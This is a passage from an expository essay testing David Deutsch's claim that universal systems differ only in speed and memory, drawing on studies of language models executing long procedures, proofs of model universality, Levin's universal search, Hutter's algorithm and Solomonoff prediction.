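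Deutsch mentions speed and memory but not accuracy, and Turing's game suggests that accuracy matters too. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple formula. Suppose each step goes right with probability p, and nobody corrects mistakes. Then the chance of getting t steps right in a row is pᵗ, and the longest task that succeeds with probability s has length

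H = ln s / ln p.

Someone who makes one error in a thousand steps has an even chance of completing 693 steps without an error, which takes less than 12 minutes at one step a second. To have an even chance of producing one of the language model's tokens without an error, a person would need an error rate of at most about one in 290 billion operations. This limit is a little too strict, because a small rounding error in one parameter would rarely change the output, but a person who lost their place in the stack would ruin everything after it.

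A language model with a written procedure to follow is in much the same position as the chess player with the printout. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (*The Illusion of Thinking*, June 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. They took 25 answers per model for each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which one moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

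With five disks, which take 31 moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right. Success rates began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to zero with more. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, so the models had not run out of room to write. They also wrote less working on the hardest puzzles than on slightly easier ones. Even when the prompt contained the complete solution procedure and the models only had to carry it out, they failed at about the same point.

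Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that reasoning models are limited in exact computation, and several replies followed within months. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The Apple group has since dropped the larger river crossings, and notes that models were already failing at a solvable one that takes 11 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which the same kinds of model wrote, with very high accuracy, a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

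Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that a student who hands an integral to a computer hasn't shown any understanding of integration. That is a fair point about their own study, but the program is more relevant to what a universal simulator can do. A model that writes a correct program and passes it to a computer has done what Deutsch expects people to do, since he never expected them to do everything in their heads.

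Sinha and colleagues argued that the failures came from carrying out a plan, not making one, and tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and at each turn named a word whose number the model had to add to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out any working, the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Errors also became more frequent as the task went on. When the researchers planted false totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models did not have this problem and could carry out much longer tasks in a single answer, with Claude 4 Sonnet reaching 432 steps and GPT-5 more than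 2,100.

### Removing the errors

Engineers have long known how to get reliable results from unreliable parts by repeating the work and comparing the results. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) applied this method to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap, non-reasoning model. Each call covered a single move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The next call started afresh from that position.

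For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It also threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because a model that rambles or ignores the format is more likely to be confused. If a single answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, then the vote gives the right move with probability

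1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With one error in a thousand, roughly the model's error rate on short answers, the formula gives the following results for the whole puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total computation grows as s log s. The overhead of Hennie and Stearns's universal machine has the same form, but for a different reason. The votes on a move can run in parallel, in which case they add very little time.

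The method assumes that the right answer is the most common one at every step and that errors are mostly independent. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle where this fails. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n pieces must swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves by sliding and jumping. Models got most moves right nearly every time, but at a few positions they were wrong more than half the time, and always in the same way. At those positions, voting picks the wrong move no matter how many votes there are. The fix was to have the model work out eight moves in a row whenever the votes disagreed, because a bad move often leads to visible trouble soon afterwards. With 13 pieces on each side, o4-mini then succeeded in 76% of runs, whereas voting on single moves had failed at that size. The hard positions also differed between models, so letting several models vote might help.

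Other work confirms that models still have difficulty with long procedures without such help. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report sudden drops in accuracy across nine kinds of puzzle, in a set of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, had seven models process long lists of simple items, such as sums and short lists to sort, with reasoning switched off. Accuracy was on average 62.8% lower on the longest documents than on the shortest. The models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong items, so they seem to have been able to do the tasks but lost their place.

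The most direct test is *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026), which had language models act as Turing's universal machine. Four models followed written instructions to simulate 116 randomly generated Turing machines, one step at a time. The machines halt after 8 to 128 steps, and a single mistake ended the run. Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 steps. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), reached step 60 without an error in fewer than a quarter of its runs that were long enough. Those runs cost $1.71 each on average, while a laptop does the same work in a tiny fraction of a second.

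In this experiment, models did better when they could see their earlier steps, whereas Meyerson and colleagues relied on hiding them. The two results may be compatible. Lima and colleagues stopped each run at the first error, so the earlier steps the models saw were always correct and could serve as good examples. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, models did worse when they saw a record full of mistakes.

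Accuracy is therefore a requirement, but it probably isn't a separate objection to Deutsch. If a simulator gets each step right more often than not, and doesn't keep making the same mistake, it can become as accurate as it needs to be by repeating steps, so the need for accuracy becomes a need for more time. People with computers hardly need to repeat steps, because ordinary chips make almost no errors.

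### Adding hardware to people

The answer now depends almost entirely on speed, and therefore on whether Deutsch is right to reply that people can adopt whatever technology makes the other system fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily.

When people use a fast computer as a tool, as they do now, the person becomes the slow part. If a computer does 99% of the steps in a project instantly, while a person does the other 1% at the old speed, the project gets only 100 times faster. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. To keep up with a system that is a million times faster, people would have to hand over all but a millionth of the thinking, and it would be odd to still call the result a person with a tool.

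People could also speed up their own thinking, which seems to be what Deutsch has in mind. If that worked, it would close the gap completely. But an AI can move to a faster chip as soon as someone copies its files, whereas nobody knows how to make a brain run faster or transfer a mind to a computer. Deutsch would say that people only lack the necessary knowledge, and he may well be right in principle. Even so, the AI would have its advantage from the start, and people might only catch up later.

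In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates how much speed alone might achieve by imagining an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would think what Einstein would have thought in a thousand years at his peak. Aaronson then adds sped-up copies of other great thinkers and suggests that together they would soon dominate the world's intellectual life.

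Pinker replied that a constant speed-up is of little use when the number of possibilities grows exponentially, as the number of possible scientific theories does. This is true of blind search. Each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, so a thousandfold speed-up lets one search theories that are only about ten bits longer. Aaronson answered that his AI wouldn't search blindly, because it would have all of Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts even before it was sped up. This seems right, but Pinker's other objection still applies, that science has to wait for experiments, as a sped-up Einstein would have had to wait for photographs of an eclipse to test general relativity.

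Aaronson's example doesn't contradict Deutsch, because the AI has a human mind and exceeds people only in speed. That speed would still let it outperform every living physicist.

### Deadlines and rivals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A system's direct reach covers the problems it can solve as it is, and its indirect reach also includes those it could solve after building better systems.

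Bostrom claims that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually create the other two. He adds that present-day humans also have the same indirect reach if they could eventually create some form of superintelligence. This is close to Deutsch's conclusion, though Bostrom doesn't infer that the differences are unimportant. The three forms may differ greatly in direct reach, and each could build the others much sooner than people could.

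The claim about indirect reach also depends on a fast mind being able to find the design for a smarter one. Universality doesn't guarantee this, and a thousand years of thinking might not be enough. If people never manage to create a superintelligence, their indirect reach is smaller, even though they could run its program if they had it.

Both replies are strong when there is no deadline. Suppose astronomers received a mathematical theory from a distant civilisation, and people needed 500 years and much better computers to work through it. They would have been slower than its inventors but would still have understood it, so it would be reasonable to call the difference one of speed.

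The replies are much weaker against a rival that is already running. If the rival thinks a thousand times as fast as people, and people need ten years to equip themselves with the same technology, it will have done 10,000 years' worth of thinking by then. It may have used some of that time to improve its own hardware, in which case people will have matched only an earlier version of it. If both sides then improve at the same rate, people stay ten years behind. Some losses are also permanent. It doesn't help a bankrupt company or an army that has surrendered that it could have matched its opponent a decade later.

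Thinking faster does not always give a system a decisive advantage. It may still have to wait for experiments, factories and deliveries, and at first it runs on machines that people own and can switch off. People could also choose to run it no faster than they can check its work. But these are reasons to think that people could limit what a faster system does, and they would apply equally to a system that was smarter in kind.

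## Where the smarter system's program would come from

In the discussion so far, people trying to match the smarter system have had its program, just as the weak chess player had a printout. Without it, they would have nothing to run with their extra speed and memory. Premise 3, that people can obtain the program, is therefore important, and Deutsch himself has explained why it is hard to satisfy.

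In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Pinker granted that a universal Turing machine could in theory speak any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby. But he thought nobody would achieve this by building one. Deutsch agreed, and said that such a machine would mainly lack knowledge, and that it can't come with more than "an infinitesimal amount built in", however big its memory is. He pointed out that his washing machine contains a universal chip, because programming a general chip is now cheaper than designing a special circuit, but the chip still only washes clothes.

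Pinker added that science has to wait for experiments, and Deutsch agreed with this too. Deutsch also argued that nobody can list in advance what knowledge a problem will require. For example, no one trying to generate more electricity in 1900 would have said that the answer lay in the properties of the uranium atom.

### An interpreter and its program

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Turing's machine U is one. Interpreters can be very small. In 2009 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods described a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols. Its table has 30 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry gives the symbol to write (one bit), the direction to move (one bit) and the next state (four bits), so the table fits in 180 bits, or about 23 typed characters.

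A language model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits, nearly nine billion times the 180 bits needed for Neary and Woods's universal machine. That machine could run the model, but only if someone wrote the model's 1.6 trillion bits on its tape. A system needs only 180 bits to be universal, and almost everything that makes one system better than another at chess or medicine is in the bits beyond those.

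### Universal language models

Language models offer a way to check this, because researchers have proved that several of them are universal. The first proof is in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023). A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on its own it has finitely many possible inputs and can't be universal. Schuurmans therefore connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to an external memory. In each cycle, a simple script fetched a prompt from the memory, sent it to the model and stored the values the model wrote in reply.

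Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each of the 15 states of Neary and Woods's machine. Only 29 different situations can arise, however long the computation runs, so Schuurmans could prove that the simulation is exact by checking the model's answer in all 29. The model was sensitive to wording. It could follow instructions of the form "if this, then that", but Schuurmans could not get it to handle "if this, then that, otherwise something else" reliably.

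The external memory and the script arguably did part of the computation, but Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) managed without them in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Their model works on one long string of symbols. It reads the two symbols at the front, writes one or two new ones at the end, and moves on by one place. The logician Hao Wang showed in 1963 that such a system can be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues translated Neary and Woods's machine into 2,027 rules of the form "if the two symbols are a and b, write c", put them all into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and checked that the model applied every rule correctly.

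This is a very slow way to compute. The model can only work through the string from front to back, so some moves require going round it many times. With a string of 100 symbols, the simulated machine needs 980,400 calls to the model to move one step to the right.

The model also contributed little, since it only had to find the right line in a list. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model could do the same job, which makes it as universal as Gemini. A 4-gram model is a table that gives the next word for each combination of the previous three words, and when used to write English, it produces nonsense after a few words.

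Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, extended the result to untrained networks. They first shortened the list to 1,857 rules and found a prompt with which Llama 4, a Meta model with public parameters, applies all of them. Then they took small networks with random parameters and, without changing those parameters, trained two helper networks to find a codebook, which turns each symbol into an input for the random network and the network's outputs back into symbols. They tried three types of network with 30 random starting points each. For networks above a modest size, every run found a codebook with which the random network applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

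Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves what they call a model's programmability, meaning how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the behaviour one wants, but doesn't give the model any computational power. They add that when a model fails at a reasoning task, one can in principle blame the prompt, because some other prompt would have worked.

This is true, but such a prompt may be extremely long. A model and a prompt together describe the behaviour they produce, so their combined length can't be less than the length of the behaviour's shortest description. A random network contains no information about chess, so the prompt or the codebook would have to contain the whole chess program. A trained model already contains a lot of relevant information, which is why a sentence of English can be enough. Most of what Lewandowski and colleagues call programmability therefore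 seems to be the knowledge that Deutsch said a universal machine lacks.

Some researchers deny that language models are universal. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a fixed transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is not Turing-complete if it stores numbers with finite precision. It can't even do arithmetic on numbers of unlimited length. But an agent that combines such networks with a memory and simple tools is Turing-complete. This is consistent with the other proofs, which all assume that the model has a memory or a string that can grow without limit. People also need external memory, such as paper, to be universal.

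Skill as an interpreter doesn't seem closely related to other abilities. When Lima and colleagues had four models simulate Turing machines, GPT-5.2 did better on long runs than the newer GPT-5.4, provided that it could see its earlier steps. Only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished a machine that ran for 128 steps. The comparison is rough because the researchers left most settings at their defaults, which may suit some models better than others.

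### Who has the code

On LessWrong, the user jimrandomh objected that nobody has the code of a future AI, and alanf replied that whoever builds the system will have it.

alanf is clearly right about a program that someone wrote by hand, such as Turochamp, but half right about a trained model. When training ends, the developers have a file of parameters that they can copy and run as often as they like, even if they don't understand it. So premise 3 is true of the developers, but not of anyone else unless the developers publish the file or somebody steals it.

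The universality proofs provide an example. Lewandowski and colleagues had also proved their result for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Outsiders could send text to this model but never had its parameters, so when Google withdrew it, they could no longer check the proof. The researchers therefore repeated the work with Llama 4.

Even if an AI system writes another one and doesn't share the code, the computers' owners could copy the code, as long as they still control the computers and the code isn't encrypted.

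The code of a trained system doesn't exist until training is finished, so even the developers can't simulate the system to decide whether to build it. Once they have the code, running it to see what it does is the same as running the system.

alanf could fairly reply that these are all questions of access. If the only thing that keeps people from matching a smarter system is that someone else has the file, the system doesn't exceed them in kind. But somebody or something had to create the program in the first place. If people could never have created it, they would depend on being given it, and it would be odd to say that they lacked only speed and memory. Deutsch's position therefore requires that a universal system can eventually find the program for itself.

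### Searching through all programs

Every program is a finite string of bits, so in principle a universal machine that goes through all the strings will eventually reach the smarter system's program. It can't run each program to completion before starting the next, because some programs never stop and the search would get stuck on the first of these.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin published a solution in 1973. Levin has recalled that it grew out of an interest in description length, which Andrey Kolmogorov had defined using Turing's universal machine. In its simplest form, the idea is to run two programs side by side when it isn't clear which will solve a problem faster, and stop when either finishes. The non-technical guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* points out that this takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone.

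Universal search does the same with all programs at once. The blog post *Universal Search* (Computational Complexity, 2003) explains it with factoring, the problem of finding numbers that divide a given number. The search lists all programs and gives the first program half of the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. Whenever a program outputs a number, the search checks whether it divides the given one. If the fastest factoring program is number i on the list, the search takes at most about 2ⁱ times as long as that program would. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the number being factored.

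A better version gives a program of n bits a share of 2⁻ⁿ of the time, so each extra bit halves the share. The shares must not add up to more than 1, but they would if every string of bits counted as a program, because the 2ⁿ strings of each length n would use up all the time by themselves. The solution is to write programs so that none is the beginning of another, as with 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Bédard proves that this always works by treating each program as the set of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start with that program. The set for a program of n bits is an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ, and the intervals can't overlap, so their total length is at most 1.

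The search can then go in rounds:

1. In round k, run every program of up to k bits from the beginning. A program of n bits gets 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ steps, which include the time for checking its answer.
2. If any program gives a correct answer, stop.
3. Otherwise go on to round k + 1, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

Round k takes at most 2ᵏ steps in total. Suppose a program of n bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It succeeds in the first round where 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ is at least t, and that round takes fewer than 2 × 2ⁿ × t steps. The earlier rounds together also take fewer than that, so the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2ⁿ × t steps, even if nobody knew beforehand that the program existed.

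This guarantee supports Deutsch, because it means a universal system with unlimited time doesn't need a printout to solve a problem that a smarter system can solve, as long as it can check the answers. However, it can take longer by a factor of 2ⁿ.

Suppose a 100-bit program, about as long as 12 typed characters, solves a problem in a million steps. Since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, the search could take about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps, even without the extra factor of 4. A chip that does 10¹⁵ steps a second would need 40 trillion years, about 3,000 times the age of the universe. A billion such chips could do it in 40,000 years, but with a 130-bit program they would need 40 trillion years again. For the ten-million-bit chess program, the factor 2ⁿ has about three million digits.

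As with the blind search through theories that Pinker described, Deutsch's usual remedy of adding hardware therefore achieves very little here.

The search can use any program that solves the problem, not just the one the smarter system uses, and there may be a shorter one that runs more slowly. The total search time depends on the program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, so the search reaches an answer sooner with a program that is ten bits shorter, as long as that program is less than about a thousand times slower. The method also needs a quick way to recognise a correct answer, which many problems don't have.

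### Better guesses

A cleverer method might avoid the factor of 2ⁿ. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether the factor could grow only polynomially with the length of the program, such as n² or n³. In some cases it clearly can't. For example, suppose a lock has a 100-bit combination and gives no clue except whether it opens. A program of slightly more than 100 bits can open it by printing the combination. But anyone who doesn't know the combination will need about 2⁹⁹ attempts on average, no matter how intelligent they are.

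Most problems aren't like this lock, because there are clues about where to look. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, explains in *The New AI* that universal search can use such clues, since the shares of time needn't depend on length and can reflect any initial bias about which programs are promising. If the right program gets a share P of the time, the search takes about 1/P times as long as the program itself. A searcher whose bias gives the right program one millionth of the time will therefore take about a million times as long as someone who already has the program, even if it is millions of bits long.

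Schmidhuber also developed practical versions, which reuse parts of their solutions to earlier, simpler problems. In one experiment, this reuse made the search 1,000 times faster and led to a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 30 disks. A speedup of 1,000 is equivalent to searching for a program that is only about ten bits shorter.

People's hunches must save far more than ten bits, since programmers regularly write working programs that are millions of bits long. Developers who train language models don't search blindly, because they use the training data at every step to work out how to adjust the parameters. This fits Deutsch's view that people create knowledge by guessing and criticising rather than by trying every string of bits.

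But it also shows a difference between universal systems that is hard to describe as one of speed or memory. Suppose two systems have the same hardware, but one gives the right program a share of one in a thousand and the other a share of one in 10⁴⁰. The first may find the program in an afternoon, while the second would not find it within the age of the universe, even if it were a million times faster. Deutsch could answer that good hunches are a kind of knowledge, which the second system can acquire. Perhaps it can, but it would have to search for that knowledge too, and its hunches about where to look may be just as bad.

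### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to replace the huge factor with a factor of 5. Levin's method wastes almost all of its time on programs that don't work. Hutter's algorithm runs a program for any length of time only after finding a proof that it is correct and a proof of how long it will take. It does three things in parallel:

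- With 10% of its time, it goes through all possible proofs. When a proof shows that some program solves the problem within a certain time limit, it adds the program and the limit to a list.
- With another 10%, it calculates what these limits are for the input it has to deal with, and keeps track of the lowest.
- With the remaining 80%, it runs the program with the lowest limit for one step, then two, then four and so on. Each time it starts again from the beginning with whichever program is the best so far.

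If a program p on the list has the time limit t(x) for the input x, the algorithm's total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time it takes to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the third process. Because the number of steps doubles each time, the run that finishes may be up to twice as long as it needs to be, and all the earlier runs together take about as long again. This makes a factor of 4, and dividing it by 80% gives 5.

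Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The school method takes about 2n³ steps, and faster methods are known. If there is a provably correct method that takes about n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm will take only about five times as long as that method for very large n, even if nobody ever discovers the method.

The exponential time is now in d and c. The constant c is the time needed to find the proof, and it doubles with each extra bit of proof length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is shorter than this paragraph, c is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. A later version reduces the factor of 5 to almost 1, but *The New AI* notes that the added constant may still make the method infeasible.

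The need for proofs is an even bigger obstacle to finding a smarter system this way. Someone would have to define in formal logic what the system is supposed to do. That is possible for chess, but nobody has a formal definition of a good research idea or a wise decision. Hutter says that for poorly specified problems the theorem "does not help at all". Even with a definition, the algorithm can't use a program that lacks a proof, however well the program works. This excludes all of today's language models, which have no such proofs.

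Hutter also derives from the theorem that the fastest program for a function is among the shortest programs that provably compute it, and that a longer program can save only a finite number of steps. This is because Hutter's algorithm is itself short, and adding a definition of the problem to it gives a program that is almost as fast as any other on large enough inputs. But the finite number of steps may be 10³⁰⁰, so a longer program that saves them is still worth having. Deutsch claims that a smarter system is only faster. Universal search and Hutter's algorithm show that this is true for a large class of problems, but the difference in speed can likewise be far too large for any technology to remove.

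### A short program can produce something smarter

All these quantities depend on program length, so one might think that the shortest program for a more intelligent system must be longer. Some people go further and argue that a mind can't make itself smarter without outside input. A program that receives no input can't produce anything with a greater description length than its own, apart from a few bits to specify when to stop, because the program already describes whatever it produces.

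Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects this argument in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). He accepts the theorem but denies that intelligence depends on description length. Suppose a program simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms (one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth), makes them compete, and prints the winner. The winner may be far more capable than anything at the start, but its description length barely exceeds the program's, because "run this tournament and print the winner" describes it completely.

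He gives a more extreme example, a program of about 400 bits that sets out simple laws of physics. After an enormously long time, life appears in the simulated universe, evolves intelligence and builds a civilisation that spans galaxies. The whole universe, including the civilisation's science, has a description length of only about 400 bits. The programmer has a much greater description length, because singling out one particular human brain takes many bits, yet the civilisation would be far better at mathematics.

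The argument Yudkowsky attacks does contain a real limit. No program can solve the halting problem for all programs much longer than itself, so one that solved it for all programs of up to a million bits would have to be about a million bits long. But making a program longer doesn't necessarily make it better at mathematics. Adding a million random bits would increase its description length by about a million bits without making it more intelligent. The limit is also far above what one would expect any program to reach. Yudkowsky would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50.

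So description length puts no useful limit on intelligence, and a simple system can produce one much smarter than itself, as natural selection did with people. This removes one possible objection to Deutsch, since people don't have to be as intelligent as a system to start a process that produces it.

But a sealed simulation can't supply every kind of knowledge. Yudkowsky argues that looking at the real stars teaches a mind hardly any mathematics that it couldn't learn from a simulated universe of the same size. But the mind can learn from the stars which universe it is in, and where. A medical researcher needs this second kind of information, because a simulated civilisation would know about its own livers, not ours.

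The other difficulty is how long this would take. Somebody would first have to find the right 400 bits among about 10¹²⁰ possibilities, and then run the program. Even if simulating each of the 10⁴⁴ organisms in the tournament took only one step, a chip that does 10¹⁵ steps a second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years, more than 200 billion times the age of the universe. Evolution on Earth took only about four billion years because vast numbers of organisms were alive at the same time.

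## Universal predictors and universal agents

Universal search runs all programs until one solves a stated problem. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published a way to use all programs at once to predict what will happen next. Nobody could build his predictor, but because it takes every computable world into account, one can prove a limit on how far a smarter system could outperform it.

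### Solomonoff's predictor

The task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. The bits could encode weather reports, chess moves or anything else that someone can write down. The predictor starts with every program that a universal machine can run, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the same share that it gets in universal search. For each new bit, it does the following:

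1. Discard every program whose output doesn't begin with the bits seen so far.
2. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, and do the same for those that print 1 next.
3. Give 0 and 1 probabilities in proportion to the two sums.

Suppose the bits so far are 010101 and only two programs are left. One has 10 bits and prints 01 repeatedly forever. The other has 16 bits and prints 010101 followed by endless 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/65,536, so the next bit is 64 times as likely to be 0 as 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that this preference for short programs needn't be an extra assumption, because a universal machine fed random coin tosses receives any particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

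If the sequence comes from a program of n bits, a predictor that always bets on the bit with the larger sum makes at most n errors, however long the sequence is. Each error rules out programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after E errors at most 2⁻ᴱ is left. But the true program is never ruled out, so at least 2⁻ⁿ is always left, and E can't be greater than n. According to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, this bound is in a sense tight.

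If the source involves chance, as a biased coin does, even someone who knows the source will make errors. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves that Solomonoff's predictor makes only slightly more errors than this person, with an excess that grows like the square root of the person's number of errors.

These results are very favourable to universal systems. Just from watching the ten-million-bit chess program play, Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about ten million errors and then predict every move correctly. It wouldn't need the printout, so premise 3, that people can obtain the smarter system's program, would hardly matter. However, universal search can take 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as a 100-bit program, even though Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 100 errors in learning that program's output. Finding a pattern may therefore take enormous computation even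 when it takes little data.

A smarter rival can't pull far ahead of it either. The usual score for predictions with probabilities is log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a fifty-fifty prediction costs one bit. Let P(x) be the probability that some computable rival gives to the whole sequence x, and M(x) the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to it. The rival is one of the possibilities that the predictor includes, with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the rival's description length. So M(x) is at least 2⁻ᴷ × P(x), and taking logarithms gives

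−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K.

A rival with a description length of 1,000 bits can get ahead of a universal predictor by at most about 1,000 bits in total, even if the sequence never ends. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that this limit holds for every sequence, whether or not a program produced it.

No computer can run this predictor, even with unlimited time. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will ever print another bit, and some programs run forever without printing one. If a computer runs all the programs for longer and longer and keeps updating the sums, its estimate of the next bit's probability approaches the correct value. But the estimate may rise and fall along the way, and there is no general way to tell how close it is. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that the halting problem also rules out any good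 computable approximation.

### The diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a more general obstacle in 1963 while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to work out a formal logic of learning from evidence. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam required a universal method to be computable and to eventually pick up every computable pattern, but no method can meet both requirements.

The proof is a diagonal argument. For any computable predictor P that always produces a guess, there is a program D that runs P on the bits so far and prints the opposite of P's guess. For example, P might guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and guess 1 if there is a tie.

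| Bits so far | P's guess | Bit that D prints |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1 | 0 |

P is wrong every time, although 01010… is a very simple pattern. Someone could improve P by adding a rule that predicts the alternation will continue whenever the last four bits alternate. But the improved predictor has its own D, which prints 010110010… and makes every guess wrong again.

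D consists of P's code and a short instruction to run it and flip the result, so D is only a fixed number of bits longer than P and needs only slightly more time. A second predictor that contains D's code can run D and get every bit right. So for any computable predictor, there is a sequence on which it gets every bit wrong and an only slightly more complex predictor gets every bit right.

The winner beats P because it has P's code and enough time to run P first, which doesn't make it more intelligent in any ordinary sense. The winner will lose just as badly to a program built to contradict it, so no computable predictor is the best one.

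Making P random helps only a little. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that D can estimate how likely P is to guess 0 or 1 at each step, and print the less likely bit. P then does no better than chance, while the predictor that contains D still gets every bit right.

A person who kept losing this game would soon notice and start saying the opposite of what they expected, but that would just be their new guess. If people are physical systems that a program can reproduce, as premise 1 implies, a machine with a complete description of the person and everything they see could work out the new guess too. The argument shows that a universal system can still lose to a rival that has its code and a little more time. It doesn't show that any existing machine could predict a person this way, because nobody has such a complete description.

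The argument fails against Solomonoff's predictor only because no program can run the predictor and print the opposite of what it predicts. If the predictor were computable, its D would be a program of some finite length n and could cause at most n errors, but D causes an error at every step. Sterkenburg considers relaxing the second requirement to accept methods that computers can only approach in the limit. The diagonal argument then applies again at the new level, because a method that is universal for the methods at one level of computability never belongs to that level. He concludes that no universal prediction method can exist.

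### Simple predictors and complex rivals

The sequences that defeat a predictor might all be more complex than any we need to predict. Legg therefore asked whether a simple program could learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity. He allowed the program unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the program predicted every bit correctly from some point on.

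By this standard, a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever. But it can't learn all sequences of that complexity. Suppose P learns every sequence with a description length of up to n bits. P fails to learn D's sequence, so that sequence's description length must be more than n bits. But D is only c bits longer than P, where c is a constant, so P is longer than n − c bits.

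Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. It contains h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough output, then follows one that agrees with the bits so far. Writing down h takes about n bits, and no program can compute h for every n. The number h plays the same role as the "advice" that lets a machine solve the halting problem.

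This seems to count against the claim that people and smarter systems differ only in speed and memory. A universal machine can be as short as 180 bits, while its rival's program may have trillions of bits. If the simple system has only its own program and a record of what the rival has done, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will ever learn to predict the rival. It would need more information, such as the rival's code, and with that information it would no longer be simple.

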